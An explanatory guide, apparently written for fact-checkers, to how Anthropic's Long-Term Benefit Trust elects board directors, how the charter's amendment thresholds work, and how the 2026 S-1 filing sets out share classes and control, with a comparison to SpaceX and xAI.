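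The Trust holds Class T shares, which Anthropic created by amending its charter when its Series C investment round closed in May 2023. These shares let the Trust elect and remove some of the directors. The board makes the decisions, and the Trust has no vote on launches. The Trust's power therefore depends on how many directors it elects, what they can decide without the rest of the board, and how hard it is for others to take that power away.

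### The number of seats and the date

In June 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, obtained Anthropic's charter and its past versions from Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) cites two parts that matter for the board: Article IV, which has about four pages on the Class T shares, and Article VIII, which sets out the board's five seats. Holders of the voting common stock elected one director, and certain holders of preferred stock, the kind that investors usually buy, elected another. The Trust's seats were to grow from one to two and then to three.

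The last step depended on a defined term, the "Final Phase-In Date". It was the earlier of two dates:

- 24 May 2027
- eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion

The fixed date shows that the four years in the 2023 announcement ran from the creation of the Class T shares in May 2023, not from the announcement later that year.

The $6 billion condition is harder to check because you can't tell from the charter whether the company has met it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post took a total of $13.7 billion by November 2024 from a Google result and concluded that the Trust probably had its majority. The conclusion was right, but the method could easily have given the wrong answer. The eight months began when the board made its determination, not necessarily when the money arrived. "Total Funds Raised" is also a defined term, so it may not match a total found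 online, which can include money investors have only promised.

Stein-Perlman gives November 2024 as the Final Phase-In Date. The board would then have made its determination eight months earlier, in March 2024, the month Amazon added $2.75 billion to its investment. The determination was not filed, so the charter of that time only partly settles the claim that the Trust could elect a majority from November 2024.

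*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October 2026 post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes a later version of the charter, which Anthropic had amended a few weeks earlier. The board now had seven seats. The Trust elected four directors, the common stockholders two and the preferred stockholders one. The amended charter is a public record, and it establishes that in September 2026 the holder of the Class T stock had the right to elect a majority of the board.

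### When the Trust filled its seats

Someone can hold the right to elect directors without having used it. Press reports and Anthropic's appointment notices give the dates on which the Trust used its right.

| Trust director | When the Trust could elect one | Director | When the director joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2023, as planned | Jay Kreps | Announced May 2024 |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings | May 2025 |
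| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell | February 2026 |
| Fourth | After the board grew beyond five seats | Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 |

The gaps for the first three are about eight, ten and fifteen months. Stein-Perlman asked in 2024 why electing Kreps had taken so long and found no answer in the charter, which lets the Trust elect directors but sets no deadline for doing so.

Anthropic's notices about new directors do not always say who appointed them. Anthropic said the Trust appointed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and an Investing.com report, *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic's board of directors* (2025), dates the appointment to 28 May 2025. But Anthropic's notice about Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, does not say who appointed him, only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board between them.

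Readers can work out the answer from the next notice. When Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined, Anthropic wrote that Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board" and listed all seven members. A majority of seven is four. Anthropic had credited the Trust with Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, so the fourth had to be Liddell, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei or Yasmin Razavi. The Amodeis hold the common stockholders' seats and Razavi the investors' seat, which leaves Liddell. loops reaches the same result by elimination. The inference is sound, but it relies on Anthropic's own count. Delaware's annual report could confirm that Liddell was a director on its filing date, but not who elected him.

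Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control*, dates Narasimhan's appointment to 14 April 2026. That was 17 months after the Trust became entitled to a majority, but 13 months before the charter's final deadline, so Anthropic kept its 2023 promise. A 2025 statement that "the Trust elects a majority of the board" would have correctly described the Trust's power, although its appointees did not yet hold a majority of seats.

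The Trust's directors held a majority on the board for less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and according to loops the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three Trust directors on a board of six. The Trust still had the right to fill a fourth seat, which would restore its majority.

### Vacancies among the trustees

The Trust has also had empty seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the serving trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024. The Trust filled neither seat until 2025, when Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, had joined.

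In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining the Trust and that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms. That left three trustees. Former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became the fourth in July. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Stubbs took one of the two open seats in October. According to these announcements, the Trust has not had its full five members since December 2023.

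The trustees have been slow to replace colleagues, and fewer people than planned have been supervising a fast-growing company. But the vacancies are not evidence that the Trust has lost any votes, because the Class T stock carries the same rights however many trustees there are. Just three were serving when the Trust appointed Narasimhan. The Trust Agreement presumably sets the number of trustees needed for a decision, but neither the company nor the Trust has published the agreement.

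Cuéllar's move also raises a question about the trustees' independence. Anthropic describes them as independent of management, without equity in the company and paid only for their time. A trustee who fits that description, as Cuéllar may have, still has a financial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic if they might later want a job there. The announcements do not disclose when Cuéllar and the company began to discuss the job or whether the Trust has a rule about such moves.

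### Who can change the rule

A right to elect directors is only as secure as the charter's rules for amending it. Under the charter Stein-Perlman read, amending the Class T terms required meeting a "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could meet it in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, one year after the Final Phase-In Date.

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
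|---|---|---|
| One vote of all voting stock | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| Separate votes of three groups | More than half of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

The Trust's own shares count towards neither route, and nor does preferred stock without a vote.

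The routes can require very different shares of the vote. In an invented example, the founders hold 20% of the votes, Series A investors 10%, other preferred stockholders 60%, and employees and others 10%. The three-group route would now require 15% from the founders, 5% from Series A and 45% from the other investors. That adds up to 65% of all votes, well below the 85% that a single vote requires. Under the earlier rule, the three-group route required just over 45%.

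Stein-Perlman said Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently large supermajorities" was misleading if it referred to these thresholds, but acknowledged that Anthropic may have meant separate thresholds in the Trust Agreement. The earlier three-group route supports his complaint because it required only a simple majority of each group.

The three-group route always needs the founders' agreement. Their power to block the single vote as well depends on their share of the votes, which the charter doesn't give. They could block it with 20%, but not with 10%, because everyone else together would have 90%, enough to pass it. Stein-Perlman tried to work out who held which shares and gave up, partly because some Series C shares carry votes and others don't.

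The amendment also needed the support of at least 75% of the board. That means four directors on a board of five, or six on a board of seven, so any two directors could block it in either case. A single Trust director on a board of five could not have blocked it, since the other four make up 80% of the board. The board vote therefore protected the Trust only once it had a second director.

Readers disagree about whether these votes would be enough without the Trust's agreement. Stein-Perlman treated them as the way to change the Trust's powers, but he noticed a provision in Article IV that seemed to forbid Anthropic from weakening the Class T holder while the stock existed. Only the holder could convert the stock. He said this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside. loops reads the September 2026 version in much the same way but accepts the result, concluding that nothing in the charter lets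 other stockholders override the Trust, so any such power must come from the Trust Agreement.

Both could be right about the text they read. A threshold in an amendment article can apply in addition to the requirement for the Trust's consent, and Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on a change that would harm its special rights. But Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the arrangement, wrote in 2023 that the charter, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts can all be amended in the same ways, including by a stockholder supermajority acting without the trustees. Anthropic may also have changed the charter since then.

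The practical difference may be small, because if a stockholder supermajority can rewrite the Trust Agreement, it might be able to make the trustees give whatever consent the charter requires. A checker can report the thresholds with confidence, but not whether the Trust could veto a change. Stein-Perlman and others who have published readings of the charter stress that they are not corporate lawyers.

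### Decisions that need more than a majority

Whoever elects most of the directors controls the board only if a majority is enough to decide. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's charter has an exception to majority rule that the September 2023 version doesn't. While the preferred stockholders have the right to elect a director, certain board decisions may need the approval of either that director or at least 61% of the directors then serving. One buyer paid Delaware $60 for the March 2025 version.

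The Trust's directors could not meet the 61% test alone with three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%). In either case they would need one more director's vote. If that vote came from the investors' director, the exception would be satisfied anyway.

The words "then serving" mean that a resignation can change the result. If the Trust had all four of its directors and one of the other three seats was empty, its directors would make up 67% of the board and could pass the test. When one of the Trust's own seats was empty after Kreps left, they made up 50%.

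The same paragraph of the 2025 charter gives the chief executive a second vote when the directors tie, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest. loops finds this rule in the September 2026 version too. A tie was impossible when all seven seats were full and everyone voted. After Kreps resigned, the three Trust directors could tie with the other three, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his second vote could then decide the matter. In a vote on dismissing him, he would presumably have a conflict and lose the extra vote. But a tied motion fails, so he would keep his job unless one of the other two sided with the Trust's directors.

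How much the 61% rule restricted the Trust depends on which decisions it covered. The list was in the Investors' Rights Agreement, a contract between Anthropic and its investors that is not public. The list could have included dismissing the chief executive, or only financial matters such as taking on large debts. A reader can conclude from the charter that Trust directors could not take some decisions alone, but not which ones.

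By September 2026 the charter no longer contained the 61% rule, according to loops, but the investors may still have their veto. Since the 2024 change in Delaware law, a company can promise an investor a veto by contract, and loops expects the Investors' Rights Agreement still gives the investors' director some powers.

### Comparing versions

The 61% rule attracted little attention at first. Even someone who had posted nearly every past version of the charter online missed it until another reader pointed it out. One new clause is easy to miss when reading a long charter, so it is better to convert both versions to text and use software to mark the differences. Changes to definitions deserve particular care, because a new meaning for "Founders" or "Total Funds Raised" can alter a threshold even if the sentence containing it stays the same.

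A comparison can also show changes to the company's purpose. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, read the copies that Stein-Perlman had put online and reported that the 2021 charter committed Anthropic to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Every later version up to 2024 replaces that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity".

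The newer wording is broader, since a long-term benefit need not be cultural, social or technological. It also emphasizes the distant future, which suits a company worried about catastrophic risks. But the change probably has little legal effect, because both phrases leave directors to judge what benefits humanity, and the word "responsibly" was there from the start.

Anthropic's notices about Fontaine and Cuéllar use a third wording, giving its mission as ensuring a safe transition through "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. This sounds closer to a commitment to safety than the charter does. Because Anthropic is a PBC, its directors must balance the benefit named in the charter with other interests, so the charter's wording is the one to quote in a claim about their legal duties.

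### Is the Trust powerless?

Before he obtained the charter, Stein-Perlman had argued that the Trust might be powerless. Stockholders could apparently change or abolish it, and Anthropic had not said how many votes this took. If a few large investors held enough votes, the trustees might avoid decisions those investors disliked, even if the investors never used their power. He suspected the terms were weak because Anthropic had not disclosed them.

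One reply is that "powerless" is too strong. The US Congress can override a president's veto with two-thirds of each house, but the veto still stops many bills. On this view, the Trust would be powerless only if stockholders could easily overrule it, such as by a simple majority. The thresholds mostly support this reply. Before November 2025, the three-group route could have succeeded with less than half of all votes, but it needed most of the founders' stock, so outside investors could not have used it alone.

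The worry about large investors has also weakened. Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, but neither holds voting shares, so neither counts towards the thresholds. They may still have influence that the charter doesn't show, because a company that needs more investment has a reason to listen to the people who might provide it.

Anthropic's silence has more than one possible explanation, so by itself it is poor evidence of whether the terms are strong or weak. The terms might be strong, and the company might not want to alarm customers or future investors, who saw the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismiss its chief executive in 2023 and take him back within days. This explanation is less convincing for the largest investors, who have probably read the terms already.

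Stein-Perlman was especially suspicious of a clause in the Trust Agreement that Morley and colleagues had mentioned. It allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough, to "enforce" the Trust. He thought this might give them a simple way to subvert the Trust. He later added that an independent person had told him the clause was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules, but he had not verified this.

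The explanation fits how purpose trusts work. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who misuse the property. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to sue, and Morley and colleagues cite the section of Delaware's purpose trust statute that permits this. The power to enforce the trust lets stockholders make the trustees follow its terms, but it does not let them vote the trustees' shares.

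A group of stockholders might still sue the trustees for neglecting stockholders' financial interests, since the trustees must see that Anthropic balances those interests against its public purpose. A court might reject the case, but trustees who are paid only for their time could find the prospect of a suit unpleasant. The seriousness of the threat depends on how much stock a group must hold to sue, and for how long. Both figures are in the unpublished agreement.

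After looking further into the shareholdings, Stein-Perlman tentatively called the amendment threshold "super reasonable", but still asked Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement. Others still stress the override. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but warns that a supermajority of investors can end the Trust. If the charter's thresholds apply, "investors" is imprecise because the founders' shares count too. Outside investors could then act without the founders only if they and any allies held 85% of the votes.

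The Trust has appointed four directors, and the charter makes its rights difficult to remove, so the available evidence does not show that it is powerless. But there is no public example of the Trust using its power against the wishes of management or investors, which would be the best test of its strength.

### What the charter leaves to other documents

The charter refers to several private agreements, and a reader can't fully interpret some of its provisions without them. A checker should list each agreement and the question it would answer.

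| Unfiled document | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Trust Agreement | How stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees, who can sue to enforce it, and how trustees take decisions |
| Investors' Rights Agreement | Which board decisions need the investors' approval |
| Voting Agreement | Who counts as a founder, and whether the Trust has promised to vote its shares in a certain way |
| Agreement on access to information | What the trustees can find out from the company |

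loops points out that the charter exempts the Trust's entry into the Voting Agreement from its rules on transferring Class T stock, which implies that the Trust is a party to the agreement. If the Trust has promised to support particular candidates, its right to elect four directors gives it less control over the board than the charter suggests. No public document shows that it has made such a promise.

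The Trust needs information to use its rights well. Morley and colleagues write that trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, but that the company can withhold some material, such as confidential customer information. The charter also requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, including five calendar days before a transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes. loops reports that Anthropic has a similar duty to give notice before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. The Trust cannot veto a transfer after receiving notice, so to stop one, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them in time.

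Some of these agreements may become public through Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, keeps the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board but describes new share classes with different voting rights. The stockholder percentages in the 2025 charter are therefore not a reliable guide to the company after the offering.

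## Reading securities filings for control and board seats

While Anthropic was private, anyone checking its governance had to buy its charter from Delaware and guess at the contracts behind it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, made much of that material free to read. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, gives 19 November as its first day as a listed company. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had already filed its own *Form S-1* (2026), dated 20 May.

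### Where the governance facts are

Registration statements are long, and Anthropic's has more than 330 pages before the financial statements start. But the facts about control are in a few places.

| Part of the filing | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Cover page | State of incorporation, share classes, votes per share, controlled-company status |
| Risk factors | The company's least flattering account of who holds power |
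| Management | Directors, committees, which directors count as independent, who selected them |
| Principal stockholders | Holdings of directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a voting class |
| Related-party transactions | Deals above $120,000 in which directors, executives, large voting holders or their families have an interest |
| Description of capital stock | A summary of each class's rights and of any takeover defences |
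| Exhibits | The full charter, bylaws and major contracts |

The risk factors are a good place to start because companies have a legal reason to be blunter there than on their websites. Investors find it hard to sue over a risk the company disclosed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that buyers of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that stockholders vote on.

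The table of principal stockholders needs more careful reading because it lists beneficial owners. Under SEC rules, a person is the beneficial owner of a share if they can vote or sell it, or can gain that power within 60 days. The same shares can therefore appear under two names, and the footnotes explain why. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's exhibits include two irrevocable proxies that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares belonging to two charities.

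Some influence comes from contracts instead of shares. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of rent for computing equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in November. These new shares have no general vote, so someone who read only the share tables would think Broadcom had no influence over Anthropic. Zinner notes that the contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

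Exhibits are more authoritative on what a charter or contract says than the prospectus, the part of the registration statement written for investors, which only summarizes these documents. But exhibits can be incomplete, because the SEC lets companies black out contract terms that are both immaterial and private or confidential. Anthropic blacked out prices, revenue targets and other terms in its commercial agreements.

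A checker also needs the right version of a filing. A company can first submit a draft to the SEC confidentially, as OpenAI has. It then files the public S-1, one or more amendments (S-1/A on EDGAR) and a final prospectus, usually a Form 424B4. The first public version contains blanks and placeholders. In October, for example, Anthropic registered $1 billion of shares, a figure it used only to calculate a fee. By Zinner's count, the public offering came to about $81 billion before the banks used their option to buy extra shares.

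The SEC does not endorse any of these versions. Its staff read a registration statement to see whether it meets the disclosure rules, and they often send the company letters asking for changes. The SEC later publishes these letters, which can show what the staff found unclear. But the staff do not investigate whether the statements are true or whether the company's governance is good. Anthropic tells investors on its cover page that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SpaceX's cover has a similar notice. The reason to trust a registration statement is that the people behind it are liable for its contents.

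### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. The general vote covers matters the company puts to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists |
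| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | One share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | One share, held by the Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

According to Zinner, who used the final prospectus, the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Trust elects four. Because these powers apply to different seats, Popular AI (2026) warns in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* against adding them together as shares of one vote. The claim that "the founders control 50.1% of Anthropic" is too imprecise to check for the same reason. The founders control 50.1% of the general vote through Class F, and that vote elects a minority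 of the board.

Share classes with unequal votes are common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class. Most such structures give the founders extra votes per share, and their control shrinks as they sell or as the company issues new stock. The Class F share, by contrast, always has 50.1/49.9, or about 1.004, times as many votes as all the Class A shares combined. If there were 10 billion Class A shares, it would have about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion, it would have about 11.04 billion, and the founders would still have 50.1% of the vote.

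Take an investor who owns 10% of all Class A shares, which would cost tens of billions of dollars:

- In the general vote, the investor has 10% of 49.9%, or 4.99%.
- For the three directors chosen by that vote, the investor would lose to Class F even with the support of every other Class A holder, by 49.9% to 50.1%.
- For the Trust's four directors, the investor has no vote at all.

The investor's claim on profits is a different figure again. Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock after the offering, Google holds 13.4%, and Anthropic has put about 5% into a Public Benefit Fund. If all of those shares are Class N, Class A makes up at most 67% of the company, and a tenth of Class A carries a claim on at most 6.7% of the profits.

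The 50.1% figure also understates the founders' voting power, because they own Class A shares too. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion together. The fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so there are roughly 17 billion shares in total, of which at most about 11 billion are Class A. The founders would then hold at least 15% of Class A, which would give them another 7% of the general vote. Voting together, they probably have about 57%.

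If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The investor's 10% would then count in full, with 4.99% coming from the investor's own shares and 5.01% through Class F.

Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the founders' company, so at least five would have to leave. Selling or donating shares would not end it quickly. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote.

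After Class F lapses, Class A holders would have the whole general vote, but the Trust would still elect most directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, by the Reuters reporters Jeffrey Dastin and Ross Kerber on KSL, says the board would also split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. If Class A holders' three seats were in different groups, they would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors at regular elections.

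### The filing beside the 2023 description

The S-1 confirms the basic design described in Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, and its stock has no economic value and no expiry date. The public benefit named in the charter is also unchanged. Zinner dates the Trust's right to a fourth director to February 2026, which helps explain how the Trust could appoint Narasimhan that April.

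The filing also gives details of the trustees' terms that the 2023 post lacked. Trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board. Popular AI points to a passage in which Anthropic denies that the trustees have any authority over strategy or daily management. That fits the 2023 account and corrects headlines about a trust that "controls Claude".

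The seats that the Trust does not fill have changed more. Outside investors no longer have their own seat, which they had under the private company's charter. Stockholders now fill all three of these seats in the general vote, and the founders hold a majority of that vote, so in practice the Trust and the founders choose the whole board. In 2023, a reader could have expected a range of stockholders to choose the directors that the Trust did not.

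Some of the wording is also more exact than before. Anthropic writes on the S-1's cover that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, which stays true even when one of the Trust's seats is empty, as it was after Kreps resigned.

Zinner's diagram of the final prospectus shows that one of the Trust's four seats has "an additional approval requirement", which the October cover page doesn't mention. A checker should look in the charter to see who must give this approval. If it is the founders or the other directors, the Trust can fill only three of seven seats by itself, which is less than a majority, and "the Trust elects a majority" would need a qualification.

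Anthropic also repeats its earlier list of the trustees' expertise, which begins with AI safety. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the other three serving trustees are Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs. Unlike the former trustee Paul Christiano, none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic hedges by writing that the Trust "is intended to operate" as a body with this expertise. It doesn't define expertise, so readers can't check the claim, but they can compare the trustees' careers with the list and form a view.

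### The Trust Agreement becomes public

On 7 October, loops complained that the Trust Agreement was still private and guessed that the share offering might bring it out. It did. Rijo's list of the S-1's 33 exhibits includes the documents that someone reading the charter had lacked:

| Exhibit | Document |
|---|---|
| 3.1 to 3.5 | Versions of the charter and bylaws |
| Among 4.1 to 4.7 | Investors' rights agreement |
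| Among 10.1 to 10.14 | A stockholders' agreement and the two charity proxies |
| 21.1 | List of subsidiaries |
| 99.1 and 99.2 | The trust and founder agreements |

Exhibit 99.1 is now a public source for questions that only the private Trust Agreement could settle before. The stockholders' agreement may replace the Voting Agreement that loops worried about, or it may be a separate contract. The only way to tell is to read the definitions in the stockholders' agreement and its clause on earlier agreements.

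With five charter and bylaw documents, a reader could also open the wrong one. A company about to list usually attaches both the charter in force on the filing date and the one that will replace it when the offering closes. Anthropic's older charter has no founder share with 50.1% of the vote, so someone who opened it by mistake could conclude that the press had invented Class F. Zinner links to a private-company charter that Anthropic attached to the first amendment to its filing, so the exhibits to amendments need checking too. After the offering closes, a certified copy from Delaware can confirm which charter took effect.

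The Trust Agreement also needs a date. The SEC uses the number 99 for additional exhibits, which are separate from the contracts that companies must file. Anthropic may not have to file every later amendment, so a checker in 2028 shouldn't assume the 2026 text is still current.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded from the S-1 that the founders will largely run Anthropic through Class F, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. If he is right, the Trust's majority on the board lasts only as long as the founders and staff tolerate it.

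"Overrule" could mean choosing different directors, reversing a decision by the Trust's directors, or changing the rules that give the Trust its seats. The S-1's cover page shows that the founders don't ordinarily have the first power. Class F votes on "the election of our directors other than the Class T directors", and Class E votes only on "certain limited matters". The founders therefore cannot use their 50.1% to outvote the Trust if it nominates someone they dislike.

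Under Delaware law, the board manages the company and stockholders vote only on certain matters, such as mergers and charter amendments. The voting power reported on the cover page therefore doesn't give stockholders a general power to reverse the board's decisions. If the Trust's directors had four votes and decided to delay a model, the founders could not order its release through a stockholder vote. The founders would still have the advantages of running the company every day, because the directors depend on them for information and for carrying out decisions.

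The remaining possibility is a change of the rules, and Mowshowitz could well be right about that. Anthropic writes that the Trust "generally" has its authority, which implies exceptions. The Reuters report describes provisions for a future in which the Trust's special stock no longer exists or someone outside the Trust holds it. Anthropic says its aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", so someone must be able to start a change of the rules.

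The employees' role is less clear because sources describe their stock differently. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the company planned to give employees a class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If the founders and the Trust were tied, employees who sided with the founders would defeat the Trust, as Mowshowitz claims. Popular AI instead describes the employees' stock, Class E, as carrying a vote on specified protections. That could weaken the founders, who already have a majority of the general vote, because they would also need the employees' approval for certain changes.

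Three provisions would decide the matter:

- the vote that the new charter requires for a change to the Class T terms, and whether the Trust must consent
- the charter's list of matters on which Class E votes
- the amendment clause in the Trust Agreement

If a change requires only the votes of Class F and Class E, Mowshowitz's reading is correct. If the charter also requires the Trust's consent, the founders and employees would need a route through the Trust Agreement. The size of the required majority also matters. Stein-Perlman found in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that one route in the older charter required 85% of the votes, well above the founders' estimated 57%.

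All three provisions are in public exhibits, so public records can settle the claim. The cover page contradicts the broad version, that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust on anything, but does not settle the narrower version, that they can change or end its powers.

Formal votes may not decide such a conflict. Stokel-Walker recalls that OpenAI reinstated its dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. The employees had no special class of stock. Anthropic's staff could put the same kind of pressure on the Trust's directors, whatever Class E allows them to vote on.

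### What controlled-company status waives

Both Anthropic and SpaceX describe themselves as controlled companies under Nasdaq rules. In a controlled company, a single person, group or company has more than half of the voting power for electing directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its usual requirements, on the reasoning that a majority holder can look after its own interests.

| Usual Nasdaq requirement | Does it apply to a controlled company? |
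|---|---|
| A majority of independent directors | No |
| A compensation committee made up of independent directors | No |
| Independent directors choose or recommend nominees to the board | No |
| An audit committee of at least three independent directors | Yes, though newly listed companies get time to comply |
| Regular meetings of the independent directors without management | Yes |

A controlled company may use the exemptions but doesn't have to, and it can still have a fully independent board, so a checker should find out which ones it uses. The company normally discloses this in the management section and, after the listing, in its yearly proxy statement too.

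Anthropic uses at least one of the exemptions for controlled companies. Reuters reports that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and that Anthropic relies on the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and governance committee. That committee gets advance notice when the trustees choose a new trustee. The notice doesn't give the committee a veto, but one of the company's top executives learns in advance who is about to join the body that elects most of the board, and may have a chance to object informally. Anyone repeating the claim that the Trust is independent of management should mention this arrangement.

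A Nasdaq listing makes claims about directors' independence easier to check because Nasdaq has a written test. A director fails it automatically if, for example, the company has employed them in the past three years or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period for anything other than board service. For everyone else, the board must decide whether a relationship would interfere with the director's judgment. Readers can check the automatic bars against public facts but not the board's judgment, although the company must describe the relationships it considered.

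Nasdaq does not require a safety committee, so a company could dissolve one without breaking Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the S-1 were Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust had elected both to the board.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX now owns xAI, and the cover of its S-1 identifies it as a Texas corporation. People checking xAI used to look in Nevada, but SpaceX's charter is in Texas. SpaceX doesn't mention a public benefit purpose on its cover, while Anthropic explains its own at length on its cover. The omission alone doesn't establish SpaceX's legal form, but the charter does, because Texas requires a public benefit corporation to declare its status there.

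SpaceX planned two classes of common stock. Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. The two classes vote together on most matters, but Class B holders have the right to elect a majority of the board.

Class B stock has ten votes per share, and the other class has one. If one person holds all the Class B stock and it makes up a fraction *b* of all shares, that person has 10*b* / (1 + 9*b*) of the combined vote. This is more than half when *b* is greater than one eleventh, so about 9.1% of the shares is enough to win any vote that the two classes take together. With 20% of the shares, the holder would have 71% of the votes.

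SpaceX left Musk's percentage blank in the May filing because it depended on the price and size of the offering. Journalists who wanted a number then had to estimate it or take it from unnamed sources. A checker should use the final prospectus and note whether the figure assumes that the banks bought their optional extra shares, since SpaceX left a separate blank for each case.

The conditions on Musk's control matter more than the missing number. He can elect most of the directors as long as he holds a majority of the Class B votes, and the rest as long as he also holds a majority of the combined votes. If SpaceX issued enough Class A stock to end his combined majority, he would still choose most of the board. SpaceX acknowledges on the cover that he will be able to control the outcome of matters that need shareholder approval. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman.

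Anthropic's founders can't use their special share to choose a majority of the board, because a separate body has that right. At SpaceX, the chief executive can choose every director who supervises him while both conditions hold, so the board's power to overrule him is a weaker reassurance than it is at Anthropic. This difference doesn't show which company makes safer decisions.

SpaceX also writes that it intends to rely on controlled-company exemptions, so it doesn't have to keep a majority of independent directors. To learn how many independent directors it has, a reader needs the list of directors in the management section and the board's findings under Nasdaq's independence test. A report that SpaceX is "exempt from having an independent board" would describe the rule accurately but could still mislead readers about how many directors are independent.

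The cover does not mention AI safety, but the SEC does not ask for that information there, so the omission is not evidence of how SpaceX oversees it. A checker can search the risk factors, the duties of each board committee and any committee charters that the company publishes. This search is fair because the cover lists SpaceX under industry code 7370, which stands for computer and data services rather than rockets. If none of those passages gave a committee or a named executive responsibility for the safety of AI models, the checker could report that SpaceX had disclosed no such responsibility. The checker could not conclude that nobody at SpaceX oversees AI safety, because an internal rule could assign the job without appearing in any filing.

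xAI's own legal form may still matter, for example if someone claims that it has its own board. Companies attach a list of their significant subsidiaries to a registration statement, with the state in which each is incorporated. The list tells a checker which state register to search for xAI's charter, if xAI survives as a separate entity.

### After the listing

A registration statement describes a company at the time of its share sale. Several kinds of later filings update that description.

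| Filing | When | Governance facts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Within 60 to 90 days of the end of the financial year, depending on the company | Risk factors, subsidiaries, current charter and bylaws |
| Proxy statement | Before the yearly stockholder meeting | Nominees, committees, independence, pay, large voting holders, how the board oversees risk |
| Current report (Form 8-K) | Within four business days of the event | Directors who join or leave, changes to the charter or bylaws, results of votes |
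| Insider reports (Forms 3, 4 and 5) | Usually within two business days of a trade | Share dealings of directors, top executives and holders of more than 10% |

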